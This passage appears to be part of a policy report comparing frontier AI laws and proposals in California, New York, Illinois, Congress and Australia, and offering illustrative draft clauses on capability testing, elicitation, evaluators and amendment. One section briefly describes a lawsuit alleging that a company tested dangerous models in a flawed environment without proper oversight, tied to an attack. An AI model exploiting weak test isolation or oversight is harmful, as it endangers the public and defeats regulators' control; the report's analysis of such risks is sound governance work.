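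Other proposals each address one part of the process. A House bill of 25 June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The effect of this duty would depend on how "dangerous" is defined, since a company that sets a high bar will have little to report. In the Senate, one draft would let the government block models, and Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a framework for testing them. Without an agreed test, officials deciding whether to block a model would have to rely on their own judgement, which is the discretion that ARI fears. Testing, in turn, may change nothing if the government has no power to block a model.

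### Australia's plan for independent evaluations

Australia's November 2026 plan would make independent evaluations mandatory. This could be more demanding than what Illinois requires, because an evaluator tests the model, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework.

The plan leaves the key terms of this duty to later legislation. Parliament would have to define which models need an evaluation, how independent the evaluator must be, and how much access it gets. It would also have to decide whether testing takes place before release, at intervals or after changes, and which results oblige the developer to act. If no result did, a developer could commission an evaluation, hand over alarming results and release the model anyway.

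Because the leading developers are based outside Australia, the most practical trigger for an Australian evaluation requirement would be offering a model to Australian users. Australia would still be unable to regulate models that foreign companies use only internally. To spare developers from repeating the same work, it could accept evaluations from the British or American government institutes, provided that the institutes had tested the version offered in Australia.

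### The texts compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and of some fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
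| Who sets the capability threshold | The statute, in general words | The developer | The developer, "in detail" | The developer |
| When tests or reports are due | Assessment before release or wider internal use, then yearly review | Report by release, internal-use summaries every three months or on the developer's schedule | As in California, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | As in New York, plus a yearly audit |
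| What they must cover | Whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, with tests that outsiders can repeat | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | As in California | As in California, plus an audit of compliance |
| What follows a bad result | No release or wider use if the risk is unreasonable | Whatever the developer's framework promises | As in California | As in California, and the auditor reports material deviations |
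| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The federal and Australian proposals are at earlier stages, and their main requirements can still change.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Government testing before release, above a compute threshold | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 |
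| Great American AI Act | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, audits and incident reports, with a power to suspend models in an emergency | Pending in a House committee in September 2026 |
| House reporting bill | Reports of dangerous capabilities | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Senate blocking proposal | A government power to block models | Draft |
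| Cantwell's framework | Testing of models | Proposal |
| Australia's plan | Mandatory independent evaluations | Plan, November 2026 |

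## How could such a rule be drafted?

Lawmakers can write the same duty in one sentence or in several pages. The three drafts below are illustrations written for this report, and no legislature has considered them. All three are meant to make developers find dangerous capabilities and act on them, but they differ in how much they let the developer decide.

The broad draft states only a purpose:

> A developer of frontier AI must keep the catastrophic risk from its models acceptably low, and must maintain and follow a written policy for doing so.

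The middle draft adds what the policy must contain and when testing must happen:

> (1) A developer must keep the catastrophic risk from each model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations acceptably low, and must maintain and follow a written policy for doing so. (2) The policy must cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. (3) For each area, the developer must publish a capability threshold and the safeguards it will apply to a model that reaches it. (4) The developer must test each new model against these thresholds before internal use and again before release.

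The middle draft is close to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, though none of them sets a date for a test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest American state bills failed to win enough support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The middle draft would therefore probably be the easiest to pass.

The detailed draft covers only biological weapons, and a full law would need similar clauses for each other danger. A regulator can amend the draft's schedules, which are lists at the end of the act.

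> 1. Scope: This Act applies to every general-purpose model of a covered developer. A covered developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or spent more than $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator may also designate a developer whose model scores within 10 points of an alert on the tasks in Schedule 2.
> 2. Definitions: "Internal use" means any use inside the company, except by evaluators and up to 20 researchers working in a sandbox. A model reaches the "biological threshold" if at least 30% of novices who use it can complete a harmless substitute for any weapon-making stage in Schedule 1.
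> 3. Trigger: A score of 55% or more on the laboratory tasks in Schedule 2 is an alert. The developer must run the tasks without safeguards, using methods at least as good as those in its own products and research.
> 4. Timing: The developer must run the tasks before internal use, before each release, every three months while the model is in use, and again within 30 days after the regulator lists a new elicitation method.
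> 5. Evaluator: An accredited evaluator whom the regulator chooses must repeat at least one test in four, without advance notice. The higher score counts.
> 6. Burden of proof: After an alert, the model counts as having reached the biological threshold unless a trial by the evaluator shows, with 95% confidence, that it has not.
> 7. Required action: The developer must notify the regulator within four business days of an alert and suspend any planned release. Within 14 days, it must apply the safeguards in Schedule 3 to every copy it controls, or take the model out of use. It may release the model once the evaluator confirms that the safeguards work or that the model is below the threshold.
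> 8. Record: The developer must keep its transcripts, prompts, tools, budgets and excluded attempts for five years, with a log of who used the model and when.
> 9. Exceptions: An update needs no full test before release if it scores at most two points above the last fully tested version on the screening questions in Schedule 2. The regulator may accept another test that the developer shows to be at least as sensitive. Accurately reporting a result is not itself a breach.

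### The detailed draft, clause by clause

The scope clause covers companies instead of individual models, so a large developer cannot avoid the rule by making a small model. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends this approach because a system's abilities come from the model, its scaffolding and its computing power together. The clause applies to a developer that reaches either of two figures. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, uses the same figures but requires a developer to reach both. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only for companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. Both proposals would leave out a small laboratory with a very capable model, which the detailed draft can cover through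 designation.

Many disputes about a breach would start with the definitions. The definition of "internal use" must allow the experiments that testing requires, so the draft exempts a team of up to 20 people working in a sandbox. That limit is arbitrary, but a regulator can count people more easily than it can decide whether use was "limited". Proposals also differ on what counts as deployment. The FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, whereas the campaign group ARI includes internal use.

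For the biological threshold, Schedule 1 would list only stages that about 10% of novices can complete with the tools available on a fixed date, so evaluators would not have to recruit a comparison group for every trial. They would still have to recheck the 10% figure from time to time, because later groups of novices may be better trained.

A legislature may prefer to define such terms later. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law does not define "severe risk", and that a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents still lacked a settled definition of a critical incident four years later.

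The rule could use a fairly cheap test with a low alert score as its trigger, and require a slow trial with novices only for models that reach that score. To check how much effort the developer put into eliciting the model's capabilities, a regulator can compare the settings used in the test with those in the company's products. This comparison is easier than deciding whether elicitation was "adequate", though it cannot reveal methods that nobody has found yet.

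The timing clause and the alert score depend on each other. At the fastest pace in the earlier example, a model gains about eight points in three months, and a test can understate its ability by another five. A model scoring just below the alert score could therefore reach about 68% before its next test, just short of the 70% that indicated the dangerous ability. If progress sped up further, the regulator would have to shorten the interval between tests or lower the alert score.

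Because the regulator chooses the evaluator, the developer cannot shop for a lenient one. Anthropic also worries about this, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also describes an agency that could act only on listed violations, including a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The regulator would then need to prove only that one of them had made the finding, which is much easier than proving the risk. But a timid evaluator could prevent any action by not making the finding.

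After an alert, the burden of proof falls on the developer. ARI takes a similar position on safeguards, where a dispute would halt further development or deployment until it is resolved. But clearing a harmless model can be expensive. If the true share of novices who can complete a stage with the model's help is 20%, a trial needs about 120 novices to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical conventions, that the share is below 30%. If the true share is 25%, the trial needs about 500. Many developers would find it cheaper to add the safeguards.

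ARI borrows the four-day deadline for notification from the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after major events, and would apply it to sudden changes in how far AI automates research. A deadline also needs a penalty that grows with delay. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for most violations is up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer that notified the regulator 30 days late could therefore owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under California's law.

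Schedule 3 would list the safeguards, including limits on who may use the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that existing threshold rules barely address who may obtain a dangerous capability. The schedule could let only approved vaccine researchers use the model's full biological capabilities. Without such a provision, a developer might have to choose between withholding a useful model from everyone and giving everyone the same weakened version.

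The record clause makes the timing clause enforceable, because a regulator can compare the access log with the test dates. Under the exceptions, ARI would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect one that corrects its own filing errors in good faith. Without these exceptions, a developer would have a reason not to look for bad results.

The two-point allowance for updates works only if the test can reliably detect a two-point change. On a test of 400 questions, chance alone can shift a score near 50% by about five points in either direction. The regulator would need thousands of questions, or many repeated runs, to detect a change that small.

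### Four hard cases

The table gives each developer's duty and the chance that a regulator could prove a breach.

| Case | Broad draft | Middle draft | Detailed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distilled model is below the compute line but close to the frontier in ability | The developer must keep the risk low if the model counts as frontier AI. Hard to prove. | Nobody has a duty, so there is no breach to prove. | A large developer must test it, and a small one must once designated. Easy to prove from a missing test. |
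| A company uses a model internally for six months before release | The developer must control the risk from the start. Hard to prove before harm occurs. | The developer must test before internal use and before release. Provable if the regulator can show when use began. | The developer must test before use, after three months and before release. Easy to prove from the access log. |
| A better elicitation method raises a score above the line | The developer must act if the risk is no longer acceptable. Hard to prove. | The developer must do what its policy promises. Provable if the promise is precise. | The developer must re-test within 30 days, then notify the regulator and add safeguards. Easy to prove from the dates. |
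| A developer updates its model every two weeks | The developer must keep the risk low throughout. Hard to prove for any one update. | The developer must test every "new model". Provable only if an update counts as one. | The developer must screen every update and run a full test after larger gains. Easy to prove from the scores. |

#### The distilled model

Suppose a laboratory with 40 staff trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, using 10²⁴ operations. The broad draft could apply, because it covers "frontier AI" without specifying an amount of compute. The regulator would first have to prove that the model counts as frontier AI. It could use the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which Brundage and colleagues quote. That definition covers a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A good model trained this way could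 easily meet that test. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a system trained on particular kinds of data can be dangerous in one area and still do badly on general benchmarks.

Counting more compute toward a model's total would not fix the middle draft. The FRONTIER Act includes compute from later fine-tuning, which covers modified copies of a large model. But a distilled model is a new model with its own parameters, so its total would seem to start from zero.

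Under the detailed draft, the regulator has to find a laboratory before designating it. It can do this if the laboratory's model is on sale or available to download, because it can run the Schedule 2 tasks itself. If the laboratory keeps the model private, the regulator may never learn that the model exists, since the draft doesn't require small developers to report themselves. A duty to register any model that reaches the alert score would close this gap, but it would also require every small developer to run the test.

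#### Six months inside the company

California's case against OpenAI shows how a government might try to enforce a broad duty. The state sued in November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack, under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

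To win on foreseeability, the state would have to show what OpenAI knew and what a careful company would have done. OpenAI's published incident reports give the state unusually good evidence. A regulator that suspected a company of careless internal use but had no incident to cite would have much less evidence.

The middle draft would let that regulator check whether a test was missed, but it doesn't define internal use, so a developer could call the first five months "research". It also allows six months between tests, during which a model that the company kept improving could gain about 16 points at the fastest pace in the earlier example. Anthropic's framework has a similar gap, because its six-monthly risk reports would cover an internal model only if it was substantially riskier than the models the company offers to customers. A model that entered use just after one report could also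 be ready for release by the next.

The detailed draft handles this case best, but it would not have covered the Hugging Face prototype, because its definition of internal use exempts training and evaluation in sandboxes. The broad draft would have, because its duty covers all risk from a developer's models. A legislature that chose the detailed draft should therefore begin it with the broad duty, to cover anything the drafters left out, and add a specific duty to isolate and monitor models during tests.

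#### A better way to ask

Suppose a model scores 52% before release, and four months later a new way of combining tools raises its score to 58% without any change to the model itself.

The middle draft leaves the response to the developer's own policy. Stelling and colleagues quote a company policy that called for new tests after six months' worth of elicitation gains. It also left some headroom in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it to reach a threshold, though the company admitted that such effects are very difficult to estimate. Under this draft, a developer that skipped such tests would be in breach only if its own policy had promised them.

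Under the detailed draft, the developer does not break the law by scoring 52% if it used its best methods at the time. If its engineers already had the better method but left it out of the test, the company has broken the trigger clause. The regulator might discover this from the record by finding the same tools in a product the company was selling when it ran the test.

No draft works well if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer can add safeguards only to copies it controls. Schedule 2 could set a lower alert score for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

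#### An update every two weeks

The middle draft requires 26 rounds of testing a year if every update counts as a new model, but if no update counts, a company could go from a weak model to a dangerous one without any new tests. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to write criteria for a "substantial modification" within 180 days. The bill defines the term as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, which is close to circular. Its examples are a new feature, a new fine-tuning option and the release of weights, so it is unclear whether ordinary retraining would count.

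Anthropic bases its trigger on ability instead. A developer would publish new test results when it releases a model that is "materially more capable" than any it has deployed before, or one of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards. This is a better trigger, but a developer could treat a one-point gain in each update as immaterial, even if the gains add up to 26 points in a year. Anthropic's six-monthly report, which must discuss changes since the last one, would show the trend only afterwards.

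The detailed draft compares each update with the last fully tested version. If each update again gained one point, the third would exceed the two-point allowance, so the developer would run a full test about every six weeks. That is a heavy burden for a company whose models score far below the alert. The regulator could reduce it by allowing larger gains for models that score below, say, 35%.

### Ways to correct a rule that turns out wrong

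The detailed draft makes most breaches easy to prove, but it contains more than a dozen numbers, and some of them will be wrong. Several drafting techniques can limit the harm these errors cause.

One option is to set a default rule and let a company use another method if it shows that the method works as well. Under section 6(d) of the American Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer can get permission to depart from a safety standard by proving that its own method keeps workers as safe as the standard would. The exceptions clause gives developers a similar choice of tests. But someone must judge each application, which brings back much of the burden of applying a broad principle.

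A rebuttable presumption, such as the one the EU attaches to its compute threshold, saves the regulator from proving something that is usually true. It becomes a burden as the threshold ages, because more harmless models cross it and the regulator has to hear every rebuttal. The detailed draft instead presumes that a model is dangerous based on its test score, which should produce fewer false alarms per model but requires testing the model first.

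Legislators can also put the figures in tables that an agency can amend. American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow a manual from two health agencies, which sorts biological agents into Biosafety Levels. According to Schuett and colleagues, each level comes with specific containment measures, including where to place sinks for handwashing. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system. An AI law could similarly keep the dates, the burden of proof and the record in the statute, and put the scores and tasks in those tables.

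The weakness of such tables is that they are slow to amend. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that an American agency would have to support its criteria with evidence and usually invite public comment, and that AI could change before this process is finished. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new coverage threshold would also have to wait at least 180 days after publication to take effect.

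The bill also lets the official raise coverage thresholds but not lower them, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. ARI's blueprint proposes a one-way rule with the opposite effect, under which each revision of the safety standards must protect the public at least as well as the last. This stops a regulator from weakening the standards in response to lobbying, but it could also keep a useless safeguard in place, because a company that wanted to remove it would have to prove that the safety margin stayed the same.

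Review dates make officials re-examine a rule even when nobody complains. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. But a review can end in a report that nobody acts on, and California's yearly recommendations on coverage could also be ignored. A stronger version would lower the alert score by a set amount each year unless the regulator published reasons for keeping it unchanged.

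An expiry clause goes further by ending the whole law unless the legislature renews it. ARI's blueprint would lapse after nine years, with an independent government review of each part beforehand. Expiry dates force a decision, but inaction can then abolish a safety rule that works. For example, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards made high-risk American chemical plants adopt security plans, but Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, and federal inspections and enforcement stopped. An AI law could let its thresholds expire but retain the duties to test and keep records, so developers would still have to test their models if the legislature were deadlocked.

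Sometimes even a fast amendment would come too late, for example if a new elicitation method made many existing models dangerous. A law could let the regulator lower the alert score immediately, for a limited time and with written reasons. Workplace law again has a precedent in section 6(c) of the 1970 Act, which lets the government issue an emergency standard without the usual consultation if workers face grave danger. The government must then replace it with a permanent standard within six months. However, courts can block an emergency standard during the emergency. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked one on Covid vaccination and testing at large employers, because it thought the agency had probably exceeded its authority.

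Current AI proposals focus on stopping particular models. ARI would let senior officials halt a model's development or use for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless they had asked a court to extend it. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last 45 days and a final one 90, and officials could renew the final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

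A power to lower a threshold would work more slowly than an order against one model, because developers would have to re-test their models before anyone knew which ones crossed the new threshold. Its advantage is that the new threshold would apply to every covered developer, so an official who wanted to punish one company would also have to impose it on that company's rivals.
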